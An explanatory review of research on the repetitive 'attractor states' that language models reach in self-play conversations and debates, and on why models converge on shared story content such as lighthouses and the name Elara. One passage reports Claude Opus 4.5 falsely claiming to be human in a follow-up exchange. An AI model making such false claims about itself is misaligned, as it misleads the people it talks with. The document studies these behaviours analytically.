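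The two copies of Opus 4.5 began by questioning each other's honesty. One claimed to have no secret inner life, and the other called this "a curiously specific denial". After several turns they agreed that they had finished, then exchanged empty messages until one remarked that trading silence was another form of the loop. Aryaj and colleagues thought Opus 4.5 got less stuck than the other models. Like Opus 4, it took an interest in its own nature and eventually fell silent, but the published excerpt has none of Opus 4's Sanskrit or talk of cosmic unity. If settled states come from a model's particular training, it makes sense that they change from one version of Claude to the next, so a finding about Opus 4 may not apply to its successors.

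With only five conversations per model, even if all five end the same way, the true rate of that ending could be as low as about 48% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). The researchers also identified the endings by reading the conversations, and "roughly consistent" was their own judgement.

One commenter used a cruder but more objective measure, which was how much the conversation files shrank when compressed. Repetitive text compresses well, so a higher ratio of original to compressed size indicates more repetition. The ratio was about 57 for Trinity Large, an open model from Arcee AI, between 17 and 57 for versions of OLMo that had been through only the first stage of post-training, and between about 10 and 12 for GPT-5.2 and the Claude models. These ratios confirm that models differ in how repetitive they become, but they don't show which content each model repeats.

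GPT-4o seems to have more than one settled state. A commenter on *models have some pretty funny attractor states* used the same set-up and got guides to "stakeholder engagement", which the copies rephrased turn after turn. Another commenter ran about 30 conversations from slightly different open-ended prompts, and most of them ended in bullet points about some technology. But when GPT-4o talked to a mystical persona named Fi, both sides wrote about stillness, breath and sanctuary. According to the first commenter, such personas are hard to produce in a test but reliably lead to this state once they appear. If these are attractors, GPT-4o has at least two basins, like the map x²(3 − 2x), and open-ended prompts usually start it in the one that leads to business or technology text.

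### Changing the subject and the roles

The seed prompts may have caused the endings. One commenter found all five "vaguely hippie-ish" and thought more clinical wording might produce something else. Aryaj and colleagues could partly answer this because they had also asked GPT-5.2 to talk about climbing. The copies began with ordinary questions about styles and ability, then discussed how difficulty grades vary between gyms. They turned this into a "translator" for grading disputes and offered several optimised versions of it. They ended up repeating "Grades are local." and "Different gym, different scale." to each other. GPT-5.2 had built and refined a tool here too, even though the subject was very different.

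In another variation, one copy played a human user, which made the conversation more normal at first. Two copies of Grok started with a question about spreadsheets, but several turns later they were writing in capital letters about fantasy football, video-game bosses and beer. Two copies of Claude also started with a spreadsheet and ended with heart emoji and a long goodbye, in which the "user" closed the laptop. Neither conversation reached the model's usual subjects, but both kept its usual manner, with Grok escalating and Claude saying goodbye.

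Group conversations provide some evidence too. The researchers built a simulation from the prompts and data of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to see what happens in longer threads. After turn 20, the Claude agents were discussing consciousness and the cosmos. However, Moltbook's own agents often discuss consciousness, so the prompts and data could have encouraged the subject.

Another commenter wondered whether these endings reveal what models prefer, since nobody else is steering the conversation. A reply argued that small local tendencies can lead a model somewhere it wouldn't choose overall, just as someone can eat every crisp in the bowl without really wanting them. Anthropic's result supports the reply. When Opus 4 had the option to leave, it stopped after seven turns, before reaching the blissful state, which would be odd if it preferred that state.

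### Forbidding GPT-5.2's habits

aryaj and colleagues made the most direct attempt to remove a settled state by writing a system prompt against GPT-5.2's habits. They included nine prohibitions, covering, among other things, protocols and frameworks, numbered versions, code, decision trees, heavy formatting, and any discussion of how AI systems think. They then asked for natural conversation, "like a person would".

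Given the seed prompt "You have complete freedom to discuss whatever you want", the copies began with a thoughtful exchange about why busy days can feel empty. By turn 22, they had built a branching decision system in which the reader picks two words from a menu and receives a single ten-minute task. By the final turn, the system had become a strict procedure for writing one paragraph, with a required opening phrase and a list of banned words.

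This is strong evidence for the view, because the model returned to its usual behaviour despite instructions that prohibited it. But the system prompt itself could have caused the behaviour, since it mentions decision trees, protocols and audit logs, and mentioning something in a prompt can make a model more likely to write about it. Giving the same nine prohibitions to Claude or Grok would test this. If they also produce decision systems by turn 22, the prompt is the cause.

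The researchers then combined the prohibitions with the request to talk about climbing, and ran this three times with similar results. The copies kept to climbing and produced no protocols, but they analysed in great technical detail how one small error of balance leads to the next. Aryaj and colleagues saw GPT-5.2's usual systematic thinking in this. That may be right, but if close attention to cause and effect counts as the same state as a numbered protocol, few conversations with GPT-5.2 would fall outside it. A fairer test would use judges who don't know which model wrote the text.

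The prohibitions were also part of the input at every turn, so the experiment shows that the habit can override them while they are present. It doesn't quite test whether the habit returns after a disturbance.

### Wyatt Walls's objections

Wyatt Walls, a commenter who had read the transcripts, raised two objections to the results for Claude Opus 4.5. The first was that the two copies seemed to know immediately that they were both AI systems, although the system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", doesn't include that information. Walls suspected that the runs had used a different system prompt, which was disabled in the published code. A model told that it is talking to another AI has an obvious reason to discuss AI. Walls added that, without such a prompt, Claude models often struggle to accept that they are talking to another Claude, and that even Opus 4.5 sometimes fails to realize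 it.

The other objection was about a conversation where one copy said it had been a human facilitator all along. Walls pointed out that the message began with "Human", which Claude's chat format apparently uses to mark the user's turn. The model had probably continued the text as if the conversation were a finished document, adding a new user's message. The other copy then replied with a question, so the announcement looked like an ending only because the conversation was cut off at 30 turns.

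The researcher largely conceded this second point in the thread of *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, replying that they had seen the announcement only once, had not run many conversations, and found the explanation plausible. The reply did not address the system prompt, but it included a follow-up exchange in which Opus 4.5 wrote that "the setup described it as a conversation between two AI instances". This is weak support for Walls's suspicion, because Opus 4.5 also falsely claimed to be human in the same message.

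These objections don't affect the results for GPT-5.2 and Grok, but they make Opus 4.5's self-examination poor evidence of what Claude does without a hint. Anthropic's experiments with Opus 4 have a similar weakness, since the copies in its published examples greet each other as AI models in their opening messages.

### How endings change during OLMo's training

Comparing models from different companies can't show which part of training matters, because the models differ in almost every respect. OLMo's developer publishes checkpoints, copies of the model saved at various points in training, so aryaj and colleagues could run the same self-play test on successive stages. They tested two versions, Instruct and Think, each with its own post-training.

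After supervised fine-tuning, the copies soon began repeating themselves. Between turns 2 and 11, the fine-tuned Instruct model fell into exact two-step cycles of empty courtesies, such as "Thank you for your kind offer!" The researchers also tested Think at several points during fine-tuning. At step 1,000, the copies repeated a list of safety policies followed by a growing chain of postscripts. At step 6,000, all five conversations fell into exact two-step cycles. In one of them, both copies kept sending the same message, which began "You're very welcome!"

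Preference tuning made the conversations more varied. The Instruct copies planned a festival and wrote programming tutorials and a fantasy story in which glowing grass revives a village's memories. Early in reinforcement learning, at steps 50 and 500, the content was richer still and ranged from gene editing to the vampire squid. By step 2,300, four of the five conversations had become what the researchers call "zen", with the copies exchanging plant emoji and short lines about being together and waiting.

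This supports the view in one respect. The checkpoints shared the same pretraining, yet their endings changed completely from stage to stage, so pretraining data can't alone determine where a model settles, and post-training must contribute a great deal.

In other respects OLMo is a counterexample. The released models, OLMo 3.1 Instruct and OLMo 3 Think, had no recognisable signature. They talked about various subjects, and some conversations ended in farewells that never finished but used new words each time. The late "zen" conversations also resemble the endings of Claude Opus 4, a model from a different developer. If unrelated models drift toward the same quiet, grateful ending, that ending isn't specific to any one of them. The sample is too small to be sure of the trend, since four "zen" endings in five conversations means the true rate at that checkpoint could be anywhere from about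 28% to 99%.

One of the researchers tentatively suggested in the comments that long self-play may erode a model's training as an assistant and return it to the behaviour of a base model, because self-play is unlike anything in post-training. The researcher acknowledged that the endings may only resemble a base model's behaviour. The early OLMo checkpoints fit the theory well, since they repeat themselves much as the base version of Llama did when it had almost no prompt. GPT-5.2's protocols fit it badly, because they look like an exaggerated version of an assistant's work.

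### Debates between copies and between different models

Ko and Geiping tested the view by measurement instead of by eye. They ran debates on 20 topics, ranging from the death penalty to Pokémon GO, with seven models, and added Claude Opus in some of the self-play results. They used the system prompt to place both participants in "a vibrant online discussion forum" and to tell one that it believed in the proposal and the other that it did not. Each debate opened with a neutral message.

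They compared endings using topic-centred text embeddings. Centring subtracts the average embedding for a topic from the embeddings of debates on that topic, so two debates about zoos don't look alike merely because both mention animals. They also had another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, score each turn for traits such as agreement and flattery.

The models had distinct profiles. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model, scoring 0.331 out of 1, against 0.116 for Qwen 3.5, the next highest. Grok 4.1 was the most argumentative. Nvidia's Nemotron combined very intense language (0.843) with strong agreement (0.837). When Ko and Geiping assigned no sides, the models' stated opinions also levelled off in different places, with Grok more supportive of the proposals and Haiku slightly against them. As with GPT-5.2's climbing conversations, a manner of talking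 recurs across topics.

Some of the change over a debate was common to all the models, though. From the first turns to the last, average agreement rose from 0.279 to 0.688 and positive sentiment from 0.156 to 0.479, while rebuttals fell from 15.7% to 6.1%. This shared shift from argument to friendliness isn't evidence that each model has its own state, even if the models express friendliness differently.

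The mixed debates, between two different models, are the best test of whether a model keeps its habits with an unfamiliar partner. Let a be the point where model A ends up when it debates itself on a topic, b the point where its partner B ends up when it debates itself, and m the point where A ends up when it debates B. Ko and Geiping define the pull on A as

α = (m − a)·(b − a) / |b − a|²

This measures how far A has moved along the line from its own usual endpoint to its partner's. It is 0 if A hasn't moved along the line, 0.5 if it has gone halfway and 1 if it has gone the whole distance.

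Claude Haiku moved least, with an average pull of 0.266, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, with 0.665. The influence was often lopsided. When Haiku debated Nemotron, Nemotron's pull was 0.538 greater than Haiku's. Haiku's partners also took on its habit of commenting on the conversation. Against Qwen 3.5, the difference was only 0.042, with a 95% interval that includes zero, which does not clearly support Ko and Geiping's description of Haiku as dominating every partner.

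The pull can be positive even when the partner has no influence. A model's endpoint varies from run to run, so a is partly random. If m is another random endpoint of model A, the average value of the numerator is the variance of a across runs, which is always positive. A model that varies more will therefore seem easier to influence. To correct for this, one can run the self-play debate a second time, use its endpoint in place of m, and subtract the resulting pull from the original.

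A simpler measure avoids this bias. Ko and Geiping compared how far apart two models' endpoints were in a mixed debate and in self-play. The mixed debates brought the models only 23.6% closer on average, so about three quarters of the distance remained. The reduction was 68% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, and about zero for Grok and Gemini Flash. A different encoder gave the same broad pattern. This is probably the study's best evidence for the view, since the models stayed mostly distinct even though each read its partner's text every other turn.

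### Testing the separation score

Whether the models have separate regions in self-play is a different question. Ko and Geiping answer it with a score that compares each model with its nearest rival. Let C be a model's set of endpoints and M the rival's. The spread W(C) is the mean squared distance from the endpoints in C to their centroid. The score is

S = D² / W(C)

where D² is the mean squared distance between an endpoint in C and one in M. In the full 384-number embeddings, all eight scores were above 1, ranging from 1.50 to 4.08. Ko and Geiping take this to mean that every model occupies a distinguishable region.

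But the score can't be below 1. Each endpoint is its set's centroid plus some deviation, and the deviations within a set average to zero. When the squared distances are averaged over all pairs, the cross terms therefore cancel, which leaves

D² = W(C) + W(M) + d²

where d is the distance between the two centroids. Dividing by W(C) gives

S = 1 + W(M)/W(C) + d²/W(C)

Neither of the last two terms can be negative, so S is at least 1 wherever the endpoints are. If the two sets are identical, then W(M) = W(C) and d = 0, so S = 2. For example, if both models have endpoints at −1 and 1 on a line, the four squared distances between the sets are 0, 4, 4 and 0, with a mean of 2. Each set has a spread of 1, so S = 2.

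Four of the eight scores are below 2. The appendix gives two other measures. The centroid measure replaces D² with the mean squared distance from the rival's endpoints to C's centroid. The F-ratio divides the variance between the models' centroids by W(C). The last column of the table, d²/W(C), can be calculated from the published figures and isolates the gap between the centroids.

| Model | Separation score | Centroid measure | F-ratio | d²/W(C) |
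|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 3.08 | 4.10 | 1.09 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 1.39 | 2.14 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 1.31 | 0.98 | 1.07 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 1.05 | 2.06 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus | 1.84 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.31 |

The centroid measure is algebraically equal to the separation score minus 1, so it adds no independent evidence. It equals 1 for identical sets, and the same four models fall below 1. The F-ratio is below 1 for five models, so their debates on different topics vary more than the models' average positions do.

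These low values don't show that the regions overlap, either. Gemini Flash is the nearest rival of all seven other models, partly because its endpoints are close together. A rival with tightly grouped endpoints makes W(M) small and lowers the score even if the centroids are far apart. Two broad sets of endpoints can also be completely separate in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

Comparing the F-ratios with chance shows that the models differ in where they end up on average. If all eight models shared a single region, their centroids would still differ slightly, because each is an average over 20 topics. The variance between centroids would then be about one twentieth of the average spread of 0.287, or about 0.014. The actual variance is 0.295, about 20 times as large. This rough calculation treats the topics as independent, but the gap is far too wide for that to matter much.

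It remains unclear whether a single endpoint is enough to identify its model. The direct test would be to train a classifier on the endpoints for some topics and test whether it can identify the model from the endpoints for the others. The study's plots look more convincing than the full embeddings because they show only the two directions in which the endpoints vary most, where every F-ratio is above 5.

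### Whether the debates move toward these regions

A model has an attractor only if debates that start far apart move closer together. Even a perfect classifier wouldn't show this, because each model has a recognisable style from its first reply, and a style that never changes would also produce separate regions at turn 20.

Ko and Geiping measured this by comparing the spread across topics at the first and last turns. The spread shrank for three models, to 60% of its starting value for Gemini Flash, 63% for GPT-4o mini and 87% for Qwen 3.5. It grew for the other five, by 31% for GPT-4.1 nano, by roughly half for Grok, Haiku and Nemotron, and by 159% for Claude Opus. Six of the eight models have exactly the same spread at the first turn, probably because that turn is the fixed opening message. If so, the measure compares the researchers' wording with the models' own, which makes it an imperfect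 test of convergence. Taken at face value, it supports a contracting loop in only three models, and Haiku, which resisted its partners most, is not one of them.

The abstract that the International Conference on Machine Learning lists for the paper goes further than these results, describing endpoint regions "specific to each model rather than to the topic". In the appendix, Ko and Geiping more cautiously describe broad regions that are organised by model but still depend on the topic.

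Their comparison of model and topic uses silhouette scores, which run from −1 to 1 and are high when points lie closer to their own group than to any other. Grouping the endpoints by model gives 0.066, and grouping them by topic gives −0.032. The model score is reliably above chance, but so close to zero that the groups must overlap heavily in the two dimensions used. The topic score is hard to interpret because centring the embeddings has already removed most of what debates on the same topic share. A fair comparison would have to score both groupings on the embeddings before centring.

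## The view that the content comes from training data and is shared across models

Training on much the same text would easily explain the heavy overlap between the models in Ko and Geiping's debates. Developers do share a good deal of training text. OLMo 3's training data, for instance, includes Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web, and WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, so some of it was written by another organisation's models.

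If shared data are the source, different models should return the same content for the same prompt. Researchers should also be able to find that content in the training data, and changing the data should change the content. The definition that eight of Watkins's models repeated word for word is an example of shared content. The lighthouse stories are a better test because the training data for one of the models that wrote them are public.

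### The lighthouse stories

Hamilton and Mimno collected their 20,000 stories from four models, each from a different developer: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and a small version of OLMo 3 Think. Each model answered five nearly identical requests, such as "Write a story." and "Please tell a story.", 1,000 times each.

A small language model then picked out the names, settings and professions in every story. Hamilton and Mimno kept the words that at least half of the models used, then separated the most common ones with a statistical method that detects abrupt changes along a curve. This left 11 core words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara; the professions keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor; and "lighthouse". At least one of them appears in 88.3% of the stories. "Keeper" appears in 48.1%, "Mara" in 16.7% and "Elara" in 13.1%.

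The 88.3% figure overstates how alike the stories are, because a single mention of a baker or a mayor is enough for a story to count. The list also includes only words that at least two of the four models used, which guarantees some sharing. Neither problem affects the 51.2% for "lighthouse". The table gives uses per million words, with 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021 for comparison.

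| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini | OLMo 3 Think | Novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 | 5.5 |
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 | 2.7 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 | 3.9 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 | 0.0 |

All four models mention lighthouses at least 240 times as often as the novelists do. They differ much more in the names they use. Gemini uses Elias most often, GPT uses Mara and OLMo uses Elara. Claude rarely uses any of the three, but it gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Hamilton and Mimno suggest that the models draw on a common pool of names, places and professions. If so, each model still uses different names from it most often, and a reader could often guess which model wrote a story from the hero's name.

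### Tracing the words through OLMo 3's data

Lighthouse keepers called Elias are not common in the text the models learned from, so their frequency there doesn't explain why they recur in generated stories. "Elias" is about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in the novels. Only 235 of 272,600 amateur stories (0.09%) from a Reddit forum for writing prompts mention a lighthouse.

Hamilton and Mimno then searched OLMo 3's training data. They trained a classifier to pick out the fiction in its pretraining set, which has about 3.9 billion documents. Some core words were about twice as common in the fiction as in the rest of the data, but still far less common than in the generated stories.

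The post-training data contain 78,958 stories, and 3,053 of them, just under 4%, include a core word. The share rises from stage to stage. (The counts for the three stages add up to 3,010, slightly less than the paper's total.)

| Stage | Stories | Stories with a core word | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| Preference tuning | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

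The rise suggests that the smaller datasets used late in training have a disproportionate influence. But preference tuning uses pairs of answers, and Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred one in each pair. If 8% of the rejected stories also contain core words, the preference data don't reward the model for using those words. Counting the rejected stories that contain core words would be an easy check.

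Comparing individual words is more informative. The figures below are again uses per million words.

| Word | Pretraining fiction | Post-training fiction | OLMo's own stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| Elias | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| mayor | 16.1 | 27.4 | 272 |
| Mara | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |
| baker | 10.6 | 11.9 | 66 |
| lighthouse | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |

OLMo favors the three names in the same order as their frequency in the post-training fiction, which is the reverse of their order in the pretraining fiction. This suggests that the names come from post-training, although three names would match a given order by chance one time in six. Frequency doesn't explain the lighthouse. Mayors are nearly three times as common as lighthouses in the post-training fiction, yet OLMo mentions lighthouses seven times as often.

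Hamilton and Mimno speculate that post-training teaches models to avoid the other kinds of story. Much of the post-training fiction is fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, and some of it is crude or sexual. A model that learned to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content would have a smaller, blander set of stories left to imitate. This probably contributes, but it can't be the whole explanation. To raise the share of core stories from 4% to 88% only by avoiding others, a model would have to avoid about 99.5% of those others, including many harmless stories that it would have no such reason to avoid.

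The tracing is also correlational and covers only OLMo, because the other three developers keep their data private. Repeating OLMo's post-training without the 3,053 stories would be the decisive experiment. Sending "Write a story." to each of OLMo's published checkpoints would take much less compute and would show when lighthouses start to appear in the stories.

### Sameness across many models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) ran a wider test in *Artificial Hivemind*. They chose 100 open-ended requests based on what real chatbot users had asked, sampled 50 responses to each from more than 70 models, and reported on 25 of the models in detail. They compared the responses by the cosine similarity of their text embeddings, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common.

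The average similarity between two models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for responses paired at random. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from unrelated companies, averaged 0.81 and shared phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our" in descriptions of phone cases. Two models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, but both were versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open, mentioning shared data pipelines and contamination with text from other models as possibilities.

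The comparison with random pairs makes these similarities look more impressive than they are, because most random pairs answer different requests, while any two answers to the same request share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Across responses from 43 of the original models, these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 when a language model sorted the ideas and 0.72 when a clustering method did. So an average similarity of 0.71 between two models isn't evidence that they had the same ideas.

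Some of the effect remains in this comparison. With one sampling method, 61.2% of the original study's pairs had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 20% to 32% of the pairs with different ideas. But the original study's pairs came from the same model, so they mainly show that models repeat themselves.

Responses to a request for a metaphor about time are better evidence that models share content. Jiang and colleagues plotted the responses of 25 models and saw two groups, one about a river and a smaller one about a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each response compared time to, without using embeddings. In 750 new responses from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% used a river and 13.6% a weaver. In 2,150 of the original responses, from 43 different models, all open-weight, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% something woven. The division into two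 groups was an oversimplification, but the river metaphor is common to models from many developers.

The river and the lighthouse probably have different origins. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so models could have learned this from almost any large collection of human writing. We don't know whether they overuse it, because neither study has human answers to compare with. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some for three prompts, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Lighthouses are rare in human fiction, so ordinary pretraining text doesn't explain them well.

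### Different choices from the same list

Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Landscape*, emphasise the differences between models. They gave six models a list of 200 story constraints, covering events, style, characters and setting, and asked them to choose the 20 most useful for planning a story. One version of the instructions was basic, one focused on quality and one focused on creativity. Each model did the task 160 times with each version, with the list in a different order each time, for a total of 2,880 runs.

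They measured a model's consistency by the Jaccard similarity of its choices in two runs, which is the number of constraints chosen in both runs divided by the number chosen in at least one. Random choices would give about 0.05.

| Model | Basic | Quality | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.307 | 0.317 | 0.255 |
| o4-mini | 0.223 | 0.242 | 0.200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.201 | 0.194 | 0.260 |
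| Claude Opus 4 | 0.186 | 0.216 | 0.217 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.148 | 0.246 |
| Qwen Max | 0.082 | 0.090 | 0.087 |

With the basic instruction, two runs of GPT-5 share between nine and ten constraints and two runs of Qwen share about three, while random choice would give two. GPT-5's choices in this task are therefore very consistent across runs, while Qwen's overlap only slightly more than chance. This difference is hard to explain by shared data alone.

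Jung and colleagues also report each model's diversity as an effective number of constraints, 1/Σpₖ², where pₖ is the share of all choices that went to constraint k. This is the inverse of the concentration score used for glitch tokens. The effective number adds little to the Jaccard similarity because the two measure nearly the same thing. Each run chooses 20 constraints, so constraint k appears in a fraction 20pₖ of the runs. Two runs therefore share Σ(20pₖ)² constraints on average, which is 400 divided by the effective number. For GPT-5 with the basic instruction, 400/42.8 gives 9.3 shared constraints and a similarity of 0.30, almost the value in the table.

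Jung and colleagues conclude that differences between models are typically larger than differences between instructions. They note one exception, GPT-5's drop under the creativity instruction, but GPT-4.1 rises by twice as much, from 0.134 to 0.246. Under the creativity instruction, every model except Qwen scores between 0.200 and 0.260. Three of the six models, including GPT-4.1, became clearly more repetitive than under the basic instruction, perhaps because asking for creativity elicits a fairly fixed set of story elements from them.

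These scores compare a model with itself, so two models with equal scores could have chosen the same constraints or completely different ones. Jung and colleagues' maps of the choices suggest that the models differ in content. For example, Claude and Gemini have similar scores with the basic instruction but cover different areas. Measuring the percentage overlap between each pair of models' choices would answer the question more directly.

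### How tuning can enlarge a small preference

Shared data may supply the pool, but something still has to turn a rare word into a dominant one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that the cause lies in the ratings used for preference tuning. People tend to like familiar, predictable text, so raters give it higher scores than its quality deserves. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias, and write the reward for answer y to prompt x as

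r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the model gave the answer before tuning, α is the strength of the bias and ε is noise. The estimate of α comes from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score, but raters still found the more probable answer more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities.

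Tuning raises the reward but also penalises the model, with strength β, for moving away from π_ref. The best solution to this trade-off has a known form: π_ref multiplied by exp(r/β). Substituting the biased reward puts (α/β) log π_ref inside the exponential, which is the same as multiplying by π_ref to the power α/β. The tuned model is therefore

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

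The exponential term is the same for all equally good answers, so tuning only raises their probabilities to the power γ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose raters consider three story ideas equally good, the model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the bias is twice the penalty (α = 2β), so γ is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.064, 0.027 and 0.027, and dividing each by their total, 0.118, gives about 0.54, 0.23 and 0.23. The most likely idea's lead grows from 10 percentage points to 31.

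Even a rare idea can dominate if each alternative is rarer. Suppose one idea has a probability of 3% and 97 others have 1% each. Raising every probability to the power of 3, then rescaling so they sum to 100%, gives the first idea 22%. A power of 5 gives it 71%. This would help to explain how a few thousand stories could have so much influence.

Raising probabilities to a power never changes their order, so the account predicts that a tuned model's most likely answer was already the most likely before tuning, at least among equally good answers. The names in OLMo's stories fit this surprisingly well. Elara is 2.0 times as common as Elias in the post-training fiction and 7.4 times as common in OLMo's stories. Elias is 2.4 times as common as Mara in the fiction and 10.5 times as common in the stories. Both changes correspond to a power of about 2.7. With only three names, this could easily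 be a coincidence, and a word's frequency in the data is only a rough stand-in for the probability of a whole answer. The word "lighthouse" doesn't fit, because in the stories it overtakes words that were more common in the data.

The formula may also overestimate the effect, because it uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while Zhang and colleagues estimated α from log-probabilities per token. If raters respond to the average per token, the power for an answer of n tokens is 1 + α/(βn). That could still be well above 1 for a short joke, but it would be close to 1 for a story of several hundred words. The estimates are good evidence that the bias exists, but much weaker evidence that it is strong enough to produce the lighthouses.

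Other work supports the idea that preference tuning absorbs raters' shared tastes. *BA-DPO* (2026) planted biases in simulated raters, including a preference for answers signed with names associated with women or with Black people. Standard preference tuning picked up the bias in every model and setting tested. The same happened with real raters' preferences about length and formatting. The experiment shows that ratings can make a model favour particular names, although none of these biases is a taste for familiar text.

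### Which stage narrows the output

Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems at successive training stages of Tulu 3, an open model family built on Llama 3.1 70B. Their score, based on how much the poems' embeddings differ, fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference tuning. About 70% of the loss came before preference tuning. Typicality bias in the ratings can't explain that part, so it is unlikely to be the main cause of the narrowing in this model family.

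The examples used for fine-tuning seem to matter. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared three versions of OLMo 3 that went through the same stages with different data. Diversity fell most sharply during fine-tuning when the fine-tuning examples came from only two other models, but during preference tuning when those examples came from a broader range of sources. This is the closest test so far of the prediction that changing the data changes the output, although it measured how varied the answers were, not what they were about. On some tasks, diversity fell almost entirely because the models gave fewer wrong answers.

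Fine-tuning doesn't always narrow a model's output. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), it can leave the output more or less varied than the target data, depending on the model and the dataset.

A language model can also act as the rater, which could create a loop in which tuned models reward ever more predictable text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) makes this seem somewhat less likely. It found that post-training made models' own writing more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable writing when they acted as judges.

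Tuned models also seem to keep many of the alternatives they rarely use. When Zhang and colleagues asked for five answers with a probability for each, instead of a single answer, diversity in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. In their examples of a story beginning "Without a goodbye", all three responses to the single-answer request opened with a woman called Elara vanishing and leaving her side of the bed cold. The request for five answers produced stories about an email from a childhood friend, the death of the last star and a dance hall where the music stops.

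The same method gives some of the clearest evidence that pretraining text shapes the range of answers available to a model. When Zhang and colleagues asked models directly for the name of a US state, the models kept repeating a few, such as California and Texas. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 for a range of states with probabilities, the probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in RedPajama, a public pretraining corpus. We would expect this match if models learned from shared text, although a model could have learned how often people mention each state without those frequencies governing its ordinary answers.

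### A slight bias over many turns

A conversation can enlarge a model's preference, as tuning can beforehand. In Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander explains Claude's "spiritual bliss" by analogy with a loop of images that the artist Gene Kogan made by giving ChatGPT a photograph and repeatedly asking for the same scene five seconds later. After hundreds of rounds, all the people had become grotesque caricatures of Black people. Alexander supposes that the model had a slight tendency to make images more diverse, too weak to notice in one picture, and that each round added a little more. By the same reasoning, a slight tendency to talk about consciousness would be invisible in an answer about flatworm genetics but could take over a long conversation between two copies of Claude.

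A simple calculation shows what this requires. Let x be how spiritual the conversation is, b the amount a single reply adds, and k the share of the existing tone that carries over to the next turn:

xₜ₊₁ = kxₜ + b

If k is less than 1, the conversation settles at b/(1 − k). With b = 0.02 and k = 0.5, it settles at 0.04, which is still hardly noticeable. With k = 0.95, it settles at 0.4, twenty times the original bias, reaching 30% of that level after seven turns and 79% after thirty. These numbers are only illustrative. This is a map of the same kind as x/2 + 1, so a disturbed conversation would return to the same level. If k is exactly 1, the tone grows without limit and there is no attractor.

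Conversations that Opus 4 was free to leave typically ended before any spiritual phase, which fits the slow build-up. The account also predicts that fresh outside material, which lowers k, should limit the drift. Claude did reach the blissful state much less often when Anthropic gave it a set task or role in tests. The account's central prediction is that each model's ending exaggerates a tendency already measurable in its single answers. Alexander gives no such measurement and calls his explanation "just a theory". His analogy is also imperfect, because each new image replaced the last, while a conversation keeps its earlier messages, including the seed prompt.

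The drift might also come from conversation itself. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* suggests that each turn might make the exchange simpler, more confident, more focused on itself or harder to contradict. The exchange would then naturally stop at statements like "everything is one", which leave nothing to dispute. But this should happen to any pair of chatbots. A commenter on the post pointed out that a GPT model settling on mathematics would count against this explanation. Later self-play results, in which GPT-5.2 wrote protocols and Grok invented cosmic words, are clearer evidence against it. The models do share the rise in agreement that Ko and Geiping measured, so conversation may well produce the friendliness while the subject comes from somewhere else.

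### The assistant as an unfinished character

Alexander traces the bias to the assistant's character. Building partly on the work of another blogger, Nostalgebraist, he thinks language models simulate characters instead of having separate traits. A developer trains a few traits into the assistant and leaves the rest of the character unspecified, and the model fills the gaps based on training text about people with those traits. If Anthropic trained Claude to be kind, curious and open-minded, the model may have filled in the rest as someone who is, in Alexander's words, "kind of a hippie", and therefore interested in consciousness.

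This would explain why models share some content and differ in the rest. Developers ask for broadly similar assistants and train them on similar text, so the characters should have a lot in common, but differences in the chosen traits should lead to different endings. Two findings fit this explanation. OLMo's endings changed from one stage of post-training to the next, and the base version of Llama 3 produced sustained role-based language only when its prompt mentioned an assistant.

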